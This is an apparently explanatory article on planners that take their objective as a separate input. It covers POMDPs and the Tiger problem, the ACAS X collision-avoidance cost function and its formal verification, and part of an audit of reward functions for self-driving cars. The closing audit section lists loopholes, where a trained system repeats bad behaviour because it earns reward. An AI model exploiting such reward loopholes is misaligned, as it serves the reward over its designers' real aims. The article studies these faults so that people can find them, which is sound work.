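# Objectives as Separate Inputs to Planners and POMDP Solvers

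## How a planner takes its objective as an input

Automated planning is the field of computer science that studies how a program can choose a course of action before it is carried out. Many planning systems keep the *world model* separate from the *objective*. The world model predicts the results of each action, with probabilities where the outcome is uncertain. The objective assigns numbers to what happens, and the aim is to maximize their total, or minimize it if the numbers are costs. A *planner*, or *solver*, is an algorithm that takes both as inputs and returns actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation that could arise.

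*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, also separates the policy and the reward from the world model, whose predictions they use. Because the objective is an input, a person can read it without reading the planner's code and replace it without rebuilding the world model. But reading the objective helps predict what a system will do only to the extent that the planner maximises it, and on problems of realistic size planners rely on approximations.

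### States, beliefs and values

The simplest standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. The planner always has the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the action.

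The planner maximises the total reward over time. This total can be a sum over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, or an infinite sum in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. It is part of the objective, like the rewards, because it determines how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one.

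In most practical problems nobody hands the planner the true state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that is almost sure it has reached the north-east corner of the fourth floor or of the seventh, and cannot tell which. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers such cases. It adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. In place of the state, the planner works with a *belief* $b$, a probability distribution over the possible states, and Bayes' rule updates it after every action and observation:

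$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum uses the world model to predict the new state from the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The resulting belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the current state, so the planner can discard the history.

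The value of a belief, meaning the most that any policy can expect to collect from it, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief. The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second sums the values of the beliefs that could result from each possible observation, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket is therefore an *expected utility*, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Exact planning chooses the action that maximizes it under the given model and objective, without approximation.

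The belief update does not use the reward function, so the reward can be replaced without changing how the planner tracks the state, though every value $V^*$ must be recomputed. Actions that gather information, such as looking or listening, need no reward of their own because the more certain beliefs they produce have higher values. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the expected immediate reward, which is calculated from the belief, seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that with a correct world model the belief gives the true probabilities, so the expected reward is the true one. If the model is incorrect, this argument no longer holds, and the planner maximises a total that differs from the true expected reward.

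### The reward as a line in a file

In planning software the separation is literal. *POMDP File Format*, the specification of the input files for a solver named pomdp-solve, requires five opening lines: the discount factor, a choice between rewards and costs, and the lists of states, actions and observations. After them come lines beginning with T for transition probabilities, O for observation probabilities and R for rewards. For the Tiger problem, a small test case with a tiger behind one of two doors, the R lines could read:

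```
R: listen     : *           : * : *    -1.0
R: open-left  : tiger-left  : * : *  -100.0
R: open-left  : tiger-right : * : *    10.0
R: open-right : tiger-left  : * : *    10.0
R: open-right : tiger-right : * : *  -100.0
```

The fields are the action, the state before it, the state after it and the observation, and an asterisk stands for any value. Other tools also keep the reward separate from the rest of the model. The Python library pomdp_py defines rewards in their own class, `RewardModel`. RDDL, a language written for planning competitions, has a reward line separate from the formulas for state changes. In the Julia library POMDPs.jl, the user defines a `reward` function alongside the functions for transitions and observations.

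A neural network trained to map observations directly to actions has no separate input for its objective, because training spreads the reward's influence throughout the network's weights. Its developers can read the reward function they used, but editing it doesn't change the network's behavior until they retrain it.

Even a file this small needs careful reading. Any reward the file omits counts as zero, so a forgotten penalty looks the same as a deliberate choice not to penalize an outcome. When two lines cover the same case, the later one takes effect, so a line further down could override the −100 above. A single word determines whether every R line gives a reward or a cost, and the discount factor is set in another part of the file.

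### The Tiger problem

The tiger is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose opening a door ends the episode and rewards are not discounted.

The belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 0.5. One growl from the left raises it to 0.85, a second to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 0.970, a third to 0.995 and a fourth to 0.999. A growl from the right exactly cancels one from the left, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more growls have come from one side than the other. If the tiger is behind one door with probability $p$, opening the other has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p)$, or $110p - 100$. This is −45 at the start,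 −6.5 at a lead of one, 6.68 at a lead of two and 9.40 at a lead of three.

A planner that looks one step ahead compares these figures with −1, the reward for listening when no action follows. Opening has the higher expected reward once $p$ exceeds 0.90, so this planner opens at a lead of two.

An exact planner listens until it has a lead of three, then opens a door. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68, while listening again and then acting optimally is worth 7.84. At a lead of three, opening is worth 9.40, while listening again can be worth at most 9, because the treasure is worth 10 and each listen subtracts 1. A planner that looks only two steps ahead opens at a lead of two, because it values opening at 6.68 and listening at 6.62. Listening is worth less here because a contradictory growl would leave the planner one step, in which it could do nothing useful. A planner that looks three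 steps ahead and replans after every growl behaves like the exact planner.

If the penalty changes from −100 to −1000, the planner that looks one step ahead waits until $p$ passes 0.989, which takes a lead of three. An exact planner waits for a lead of four.

| Penalty for the tiger | Planner | Lead before opening | Belief on opening | Chance of meeting the tiger | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
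| −100 | one step ahead | 2 | 0.970 | 3.0% | 3.99 |
| −100 | exact | 3 | 0.995 | 0.5% | 5.16 |
| −1000 | one step ahead | 3 | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.24 |
| −1000 | exact | 4 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 3.32 |

Changing the penalty made the agent wait for a lead of one more growl before opening a door. Replacing the shortcut with exact planning had the same effect, and the two middle rows describe identical behaviour. The penalty appears on two lines of the file above, one for each door, and it is easy to miss one. Changing only the left door's line would produce a short-sighted planner that opens the right door at a lead of two and the left door at a lead of three.

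The same rewards can produce different behaviour when the rest of the problem changes. In the original version by Kaelbling and colleagues, the tiger moves behind a random door after each opening, play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less. The optimal rule is to open a door once the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65 and kept the rewards the same, the optimal lead rose from two to five.

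### Computing expected utility, and acting as if

To compute expected utility literally, a program needs a probability for every hidden state and a number for every outcome. It must then compute the sum for every available plan, except those it can prove it may skip. A plan has to specify what to do after each possible observation, because the right second action depends on what the first one revealed. Kaelbling and colleagues draw it as a *policy tree*: an action at the root, a branch for each observation, and another action at the end of each branch, repeated to the depth of the tree. With $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations, a tree of depth $t$ has $(|\Omega|^t - 1)/(|\Omega| - 1)$ nodes, each of which can hold any action. Their version of the Tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives 3 trees of depth one, 27 of depth two, 2,187 of depth three and more than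 14 million of depth four. Exact solvers reduce these numbers by pruning trees that are not best for any belief, which leaves only five of the 27 at depth two.

Many systems behave as if they maximised a utility without computing one. Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, extract a *plan graph* from the solution of their Tiger problem. The graph has a few nodes, each with an action and an arrow for each possible growl. To run it, a machine needs only a pointer to the current node. The machine listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, which is optimal, but it doesn't track a belief state or add up rewards at run time. The graph doesn't contain the −100 penalty, so anyone who wants a more cautious agent has to edit the problem file and solve the problem again.

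Describing behaviour as utility maximisation also doesn't fully determine the utility. In the version that ends when a door opens, an exact planner waits for a lead of three with any penalty from about 53 to about 315. A planner that looks one step ahead does the same with any penalty from about 354 to about 2,000. Because these ranges don't overlap, the penalty an observer inferred from the waiting alone would depend on which planner they assumed was running. The penalty can be read directly from the R line, which is perhaps the plainest argument for having one.

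A planner can also choose the right actions after miscalculating their values. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) describes QMDP, a shortcut that assumes all uncertainty about the state will vanish after the next step. In the Tiger problem, QMDP values listening at 9, from losing one point and then gaining ten for certain, but the true value at the outset is 5.16. With its estimate, QMDP opens a door at a lead of three, or four with the larger penalty, just as exact planning would. If the agent can also wait for a step without losing points or learning anything, QMDP values waiting at 10. The value of opening a door never quite reaches 10, so the agent waits forever. Ross and colleagues identify the general fault that, under such a method, an action whose only use is to gather information is never worth its penalty.

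### Why planners approximate

An ordinary MDP, in which the planner can see the state, can be solved exactly in time that grows polynomially with the size of its description. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that when states are hidden, finding the best policy for a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Such problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. They also found that, even after unlimited computation in advance, there is most likely no way to store an optimal POMDP policy compactly and run it quickly.

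The difficulty comes from partial information, not from a complete lack of it. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete, and so presumably easier, when the agent never observes anything, and also when it sees either the true state or nothing at each step. If the agent can also receive ambiguous observations, the problem is PSPACE-hard again, even if every step brings some chance of seeing the true state.

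With an infinite horizon, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every POMDP and every target whether some policy reaches the target. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for both discounted and undiscounted totals in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. In the discounted case, the value can still be approximated because distant rewards contribute little. Cutting the plan off after $N$ steps changes the total by at most $\gamma^N \max|r|/(1-\gamma)$, a bound that *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses to show that the value is computable to any precision. However, the plan may need to be long. With rewards no larger than 100 and a discount factor of 0.95, guaranteeing an error below one point takes 149 steps, and with two observations a policy tree of that depth has about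 $7 \times 10^{44}$ nodes, each of which needs an action.

Without discounting, even approximation can fail. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall that no algorithm can estimate the best achievable chance of reaching a target state for every POMDP, even to within a third. They then prove that this can be done when the previous state, action and observation together determine the new state, as in the version of the Tiger problem that ends when a door opens. The impossibility result is about the worst case, and a particular problem may be far easier.

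Exact solvers have nonetheless scaled poorly in practice. Kaelbling and colleagues reported in 1998 that their algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) presented a solver that outperformed earlier tools on a harder variant, in which the policy must do well in the worst of several possible worlds, but the longest horizon it solved was seven steps.

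Designers therefore use approximate methods. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, unless some widely held conjectures about complexity are false, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best. Some slower methods do measure their own error. Heuristic search value iteration, for instance, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of a discounted problem and narrows the gap between them, so the user can see how far from optimal the current plan might be.

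The kind of approximation also affects how easily people can change the objective. *Offline* solvers compute a whole policy in advance. Ross and colleagues note that this often takes more than an hour on large problems, and that a small change in the world's dynamics can require hours or days of recomputation. Changing the reward likewise has no effect on a finished policy until someone runs the solver again. *Online* planners search ahead from the current belief at each step, so an edited reward takes effect at the next decision. Ross and colleagues recommend them for tasks in which the reward function changes regularly. However, online planners have limited time to compute each decision, because they must act before the situation changes.

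### Two questions for any such system

Two questions apply to every working system with a separate objective, from aircraft collision avoidance to robots that plan with learned world models. The first is what the separation does for the people responsible for the system, who may want to audit the objective for faults, correct it or replace it. The second is how far the planner is from exact planning, given its horizon, its treatment of uncertainty and the number of possibilities it skips.

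An auditor can get the first question wrong without answering the second. An auditor who reads −1000 in the Tiger file and assumes exact planning will predict that the planner opens a door only when growls from one side outnumber those from the other by four. If the planner looks only one step ahead, it will open a door at a difference of three, and the chance of meeting the tiger will be more than five times what the auditor calculated.

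## ACAS X: aircraft collision avoidance computed from a cost function

Large airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks possible. The system in service today, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows hand-written rules and has no separate objective to read or replace. For its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), engineers supply a world model and a separate objective, written as a cost function, and a computer uses them to work out the advice in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on the system in 2009, and Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led much of the design.

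### The rules of TCAS

Congress required TCAS after two collisions over California, one at San Diego in 1978 that killed 144 people and one at Cerritos in 1986 that killed 82. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS works. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough. The resulting instruction is called a *resolution advisory*, whereas a *traffic advisory* only warns the crew that another aircraft is close.

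That outline is simple, but sensors are noisy and pilots react differently, so designers spent decades adding rules to cope. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that TCAS had come to contain rules "whose justification has been lost", and that an attempt to correct one part of the logic had unexpectedly affected other parts. Version 7.1 made only a few changes, yet its development and validation took nearly six years, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*.

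The rules could also fail when a pilot did something the rules did not cover. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not permit a reversal in that situation. Designers later added a rule to allow it.

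### The model and the costs

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) presents the new method in a simplified form, with two aircraft approaching head-on and neither turning. Five variables describe the situation: the altitude of the intruder relative to the pilot's own aircraft, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time left until they pass, and the current advisory, including how long the pilot will take to respond to it. Each variable takes a limited set of values, such as altitudes 100 ft apart, which gives 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23, or about 8.7 million, states.

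The world model gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one second. When no advisory is in force, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random, usually by a few feet per second squared. The pilot carries out each advisory exactly, starting five seconds after a first advisory or three seconds after a changed one.

The cost function fits in a short table:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
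| Near collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory (from climb to descend, or the opposite) | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory (to a faster climb or descent) | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

A near collision means the aircraft pass within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The last line is a small reward that leads the planner to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Later versions added a cost that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one, so telling a descending aircraft to level off costs less than telling it to climb.

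Anyone can see from these numbers that, leaving the smaller terms aside, an advisory is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. That threshold may not be the right one, since Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", beyond giving an alert a much lower cost than a near collision.

### One step backwards from a near collision

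Dynamic programming starts at the moment when the aircraft pass, where the costs are known, and works backwards one second at a time. If $J_{k-1}(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s'$ with $k-1$ seconds to go, then the lowest expected cost one second earlier is

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards, no discounting and a known state. A small example of a single step divides altitude into 100 ft blocks and assumes that pilots respond at once. An aircraft with no advisory stays in its block with probability 0.5 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.25 each. An aircraft told to climb rises one block with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1 and stays in its block with probability 0.1. For an aircraft told to descend, the probabilities are the same but the movement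 is downward. Being in the intruder's block at the moment of passing has a cost of 1, and being in any other block has a cost of 0.

One second earlier, an aircraft in the intruder's block has a 0.5 chance of staying there if it receives no advisory, so the expected cost is 0.5 − 0.0001. A climb leaves a 0.1 chance of staying and adds 0.01 for the advisory, which makes 0.11. The same sum for two other positions gives:

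| Position one second before passing | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same block as the intruder | 0.4999 | 0.1100 | 0.1100 |
| One block above | 0.2499 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Two blocks above | −0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.1100 |

The lowest number in each row becomes the value of that state, and the computer then repeats the calculation for one second earlier. Two seconds before passing, waiting has an expected cost of 0.0599 for an aircraft in the intruder's block, because the aircraft can still receive an advisory one second later. Issuing the climb advisory now has an expected cost of about 0.02, so it is better than waiting. The calculation accounts for every possible sequence of movements without listing them all, which would be impossible because there are more sequences than particles in the universe.

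For the simplified problem, a single processor core computed the whole 263-megabyte table in under a minute. In flight, the system takes new measurements every second, looks up the expected cost of each advisory, and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. In one simulated encounter, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, no advisory 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the system issued a descend advisory. The aircraft passed 396 ft apart. In the same encounter, TCAS first issued a climb advisory and reversed it ten seconds later. The aircraft passed 94 ft apart, close enough to count as a near collision.

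The resulting behaviour surprised some people who had worked on TCAS for years. If two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the optimised logic delays its first advisory for a while to see which ends up higher, whereas TCAS does not. In the simplified version, the optimised logic also issues no first advisory in the last five seconds. The modelled pilot takes five seconds to respond, so a later advisory would add 0.01 to the cost without changing the outcome. When designers allow for some pilots to respond faster, the system alerts later into the encounter. The five-second cutoff comes from an assumption in the world model, so an auditor looking for its cause would find no error in the cost function.

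Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran TCAS and the optimised logic on a million simulated encounters. The optimised logic had 3 near collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS, and issued about 30 percent fewer alerts. The encounters came from the same model that the planner had used to compute its table, which favours the planner. The report describes them as a stress test, not an estimate of performance in real airspace.

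### Nine versions in fifteen months

The harder test was whether the table would suit pilots and controllers. Holland and colleagues describe how the team tuned it. The team computed a table and ran it on millions of encounters generated from nine months of US radar data, and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They then listed what was worse than TCAS, changed the costs that seemed responsible, and computed a new table. They went through nine versions in fifteen months.

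The early versions were safer than TCAS but would have been hard to fly with. The first three issued fewer alerts in total but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost for departing from the current vertical rate. The planner then replaced many of these instructions with ones to level off or limit the vertical rate, and the final version issued 28 percent fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

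The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any second reversal infinite. The first version also issued 54 percent more advisories that took an aircraft through the intruder's altitude, which pilots distrust, while the last version issued 53 percent fewer.

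The main measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The risk ratio was 3.60 percent for TCAS and 59 percent lower, at 1.48 percent, for the ninth version of ACAS X. ACAS X halved the near collisions that the system itself causes, from 1.62 to 0.81 percent, and cut those it fails to prevent by about two thirds.

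The figure for alerts is less certain, because the abstract and the summary table give a reduction of 59 percent compared with TCAS, while the text on the ninth version gives 50 percent. The reduction in reversals also differs, at 65 percent in the table and 68 percent in the text. Holland and colleagues do not explain either difference. Reductions in alerts at thirteen individual terminal areas ranged from 43 to 67 percent, which fits either figure. ACAS X did slightly worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6 percent more often because it begins with the mildest one that should be safe.

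Changing the costs could not fix every problem. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that, after six rounds of tuning, ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The world model did not represent such approaches, so the system treated aircraft flying side by side to their own runways as if they might turn toward each other. The designers therefore computed a separate table for these approaches.

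### What the costs mean after tuning

Taken literally, the first cost function makes a hundred alerts as bad as one near collision. There is no sign that a regulator or an airline chose that ratio. The later costs are even harder to read as value judgements, because the team kept whichever numbers produced good results in simulation. Researchers often tune rewards for self-driving cars in the same way.

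The infinite cost of a second reversal is really a rule, written into the cost function because the planner can take rules only in the form of costs. As a statement of values, it would mean that a second reversal is worse than any number of collisions, which nobody believes. TCAS has a similar rule, which allows only one reversal when the geometry of an encounter changes. The designers had set out to replace such rules with an optimisation, but they put this one back. It may be a good rule, since pilots who hear a string of contradictory orders may stop obeying them. But the world model did not include that loss of trust, so the optimisation could not account for it.

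Tuning costs can also hide mistakes made elsewhere. Suppose the world model exaggerates how much intruders change altitude. The planner will then alert too often, and raising the cost of an alert will make the alert rate look right again. But the new cost is correct only in combination with the flawed model, so if somebody later improves the model and leaves the costs alone, the system will alert too seldom. For the same reason, an auditor cannot judge a tuned cost by whether it matches what people care about. When the planner is limited, a cost that differs from the designer's real aim may even serve that aim better.

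The team's real objective was written down separately from the cost function. It was for ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on the risk ratio and on the rate of each kind of alert. The cost function was a means of reaching those targets. Holland and colleagues planned to automate the search for costs that meet them, which would make the targets the objective in practice. An auditor would therefore learn more from the targets than from the costs about what the designers wanted.

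The separation is still useful. When the first version reversed too often, the team knew which numbers to change, and the optimisation updated the whole table. To fix the same problem in TCAS, an engineer would have had to find every rule that could trigger a reversal. Comparing fifteen months with six years is not quite fair, because the fifteen months produced a prototype for a test flight, while the six years included validation of a system for airline use. Still, nine complete redesigns in fifteen months would have been impractical with hand-written rules.

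### How far the table is from exact planning

The planner finds the best advisory for the problem it is given, but that problem is simpler than the real one in several ways.

When an aircraft is between grid points, the system averages the values of the surrounding points, giving nearer ones more weight. This can understate the cost of a near collision. In the 2011 version, the altitude points are 100 ft apart, so at the moment of passing only the point at zero counts as a near collision. Two aircraft passing 50 ft apart vertically are halfway between a point with a cost of 1 and a point with a cost of 0, so the system gives them a cost of 0.5, although the official definition counts this as a near collision and the cost should be 1. A later version reduced the error by placing the points 50 ft apart near the intruder's altitude.

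A finer grid, or one with more variables, soon becomes too large to compute. To allow for turns, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore split the problem into vertical movement, which the advisories control, and horizontal movement, which they do not. The planner solves each part separately and combines the results in flight. If there are several intruders, it computes the costs for each one separately and then merges them.

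Then there is uncertainty about the present state. ACAS X tracks a belief, in the form of weighted samples of where the aircraft might be and how fast they might be moving. An exact planner would need a value for every possible belief, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos judged that infeasible. They used QMDP, the shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. It averages the table's costs over the belief $b$ and picks the advisory with the lowest result:

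$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a)$$

In the small example, suppose the sensors leave a 60 percent chance that the aircraft is two blocks above the intruder and a 40 percent chance that it is in the same block. The average cost is 0.20 for no advisory, 0.05 for a climb and 0.11 for a descent, so QMDP issues a climb advisory. A system that acted only on the most likely position would issue no advisory, leaving a 20 percent chance of a near collision.

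QMDP assigns no value to gathering information, but this matters much less here than in the Tiger problem because the sensors report every second whatever the pilots do, and no advisory is meant to get a better measurement. The system can still wait to see which way an intruder will go when that is useful, because the table already includes uncertainty about future movement.

The last departure happens on board the aircraft, where the system can add further costs, known as *online costs*, after the table lookup. These cover matters that the optimisation left out, such as coordination with the other aircraft's system so that the two aircraft do not both climb. They can therefore change the advice in ways that the planner did not account for when it computed the table.

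### Checking the table against a proof

Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues warned in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand optimised logic by reading it. The warning applies to ACAS X, whose logic is a table of millions of costs. The designers charted the best advisory in different situations and looked for areas that made no sense. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared the system's advice with a mathematical proof of safety.

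The researchers first worked out the *safe region* for each advisory, meaning all the positions and speeds from which no near collision can occur if the pilot obeys. A proof checker confirmed that the formulas for these regions were correct, assuming that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, and the system knows exactly where both aircraft are. The researchers then compared the regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table.

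With a pilot who responds after three seconds, 97.7 percent of the points passed, meaning that either the table's advisory was safe or no safe advisory existed. The remaining 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was unsafe but a safe one existed.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass through the same altitude well before they met horizontally. The table returns an advisory not to climb. The aircraft levels off, the intruder descends to its altitude, and about 20 seconds later they pass within 67 ft vertically, with almost no horizontal separation. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the designers began working to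 improve those estimates.

The 2.3 percent counts every grid point equally, including situations that hardly ever arise, so it is not the chance of bad advice in flight. The method also assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, so it rejects advice that ACAS X would have corrected a few seconds later. The check is too lenient in other respects. It covers only the grid points, although averaging between them can produce an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points, and it leaves out the online costs.

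This audit checked the planner's output. It could not show whether 0.01 was a sensible cost for an alert, or whether the system alerted too often, because a needless alert can be safe. The fault behind the levelling-off example was in the timing estimates, so reading the cost function would not have uncovered it. ACAS X needed audits of both the objective and the output because they find different mistakes.

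Jeannin and colleagues suggested three ways to use the safe regions in the system: adding a very high cost for unsafe advisories before the optimisation, adding one in flight, or replacing any unsafe advisory with a safe one just before the pilot hears it. Only the first would let the planner account for the restriction when choosing advisories earlier in an encounter. Their longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), extends the proofs to advisories that change during an encounter. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops another assumption and lets the two pilots decide independently.

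### Not yet in service

The technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was complete by 2018, but no aircraft was using the system in operation as of a January 2026 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and before then Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for European airspace. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

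The expected safety gain has also shrunk. Holland and colleagues found a 59 percent reduction in near collisions for their prototype. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which added ACAS Xa to the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, gives a reduction of about 20 percent compared with TCAS 7.1. The later figure is the better guide to what airlines could install.

The NTSB's report concerned the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington on January 29, 2025, as the airliner came in to land. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. Neither aircraft had ACAS X. The airliner had TCAS, and the helicopter had no collision avoidance system. About 20 seconds before the collision, at a height of 448 ft, the airliner's crew heard a traffic advisory. They received no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS blocks these instructions,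 called resolution advisories, below 900 ft when an aircraft is descending.

Engineers had set that limit because aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of those false alarms, but nobody had adjusted the limit.

ACAS Xa also has a 900 ft limit, which appears to be a separate rule outside the planner's cost function. An FAA presentation on ways to modify ACAS X distinguishes offline costs, which go into the table, from online costs, which the aircraft applies in flight. It lists near collisions, alerts, reversals, strengthening and the reward for not alerting as costs in the optimisation, and appears to place the "alert inhibit altitude" among the online costs. Jeannin and colleagues also write that the system handles closeness to the ground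 after the lookup. The 2011 table could not have contained such a limit because it recorded altitude relative to the intruder and had no variable for height above the ground, although Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos mentioned that designers could add one.

Keeping the limit separate makes it easy to change, since nobody has to recompute the table. But an auditor could read every cost in the optimisation and never learn that the system stops issuing advisories near the ground. The planner also computes the cost of waiting as if it can still issue an advisory later, which is false for an aircraft about to descend through 900 ft. In the small example, waiting at two seconds before passing had an expected cost of 0.06. If the limit blocks the advisory one second later, the true figure is 0.37. An exact planner that modelled the limit would sometimes alert earlier, before the limit took effect.

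The NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely use lower limits and, if so, to require them. In a tabletop study, NASA compared the present limit with one of 500 ft. In one scenario, an aircraft on approach met an intruder flying at 500 ft. With the present limit, the crew received only a traffic advisory, at 990 ft, but with the 500 ft limit they also received an instruction to climb, at 750 ft.

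A limit of 500 ft might not have helped over the Potomac, because the airliner was already at 500 ft about 30 seconds before the collision, but an earlier warning might have. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB estimated that a collision avoidance system able to receive other aircraft's broadcast position reports, as ACAS X can, could have first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. Equipping the helicopter might also have helped. When investigators simulated the accident with an unfinished helicopter version of ACAS X on board, the risk of a near collision fell by more than half, even with the airliner's limits unchanged, according to slides that the NTSB (2026) presented at its board meeting.

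## An audit of reward functions written for self-driving cars

People found most of the faults in ACAS X by running the system or checking its table of advice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested how many faults an auditor can find by reading the objective alone. They examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a program learns a policy by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving rewards. Without training or running any of the systems, they calculated the total reward for a few simple trips. Most of the reward functions they could score gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

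In "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving", Knox and colleagues review 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. These include every one that they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from venues that specialise in driving. They chose ten for closer study. The total reward for a trip can depend on the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending the trip, but only one of the ten papers fully described all four, so Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the researchers who wrote the other papers.

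### The eight checks

| Check | Sign of trouble | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of a result | a fault |
| Preference order | A higher total for a trip that people agree is worse | a fault |
| Indifference point | Driving scores better than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | a fault |
| Loopholes | A trained system repeats bad behaviour because it earns reward | a fault |
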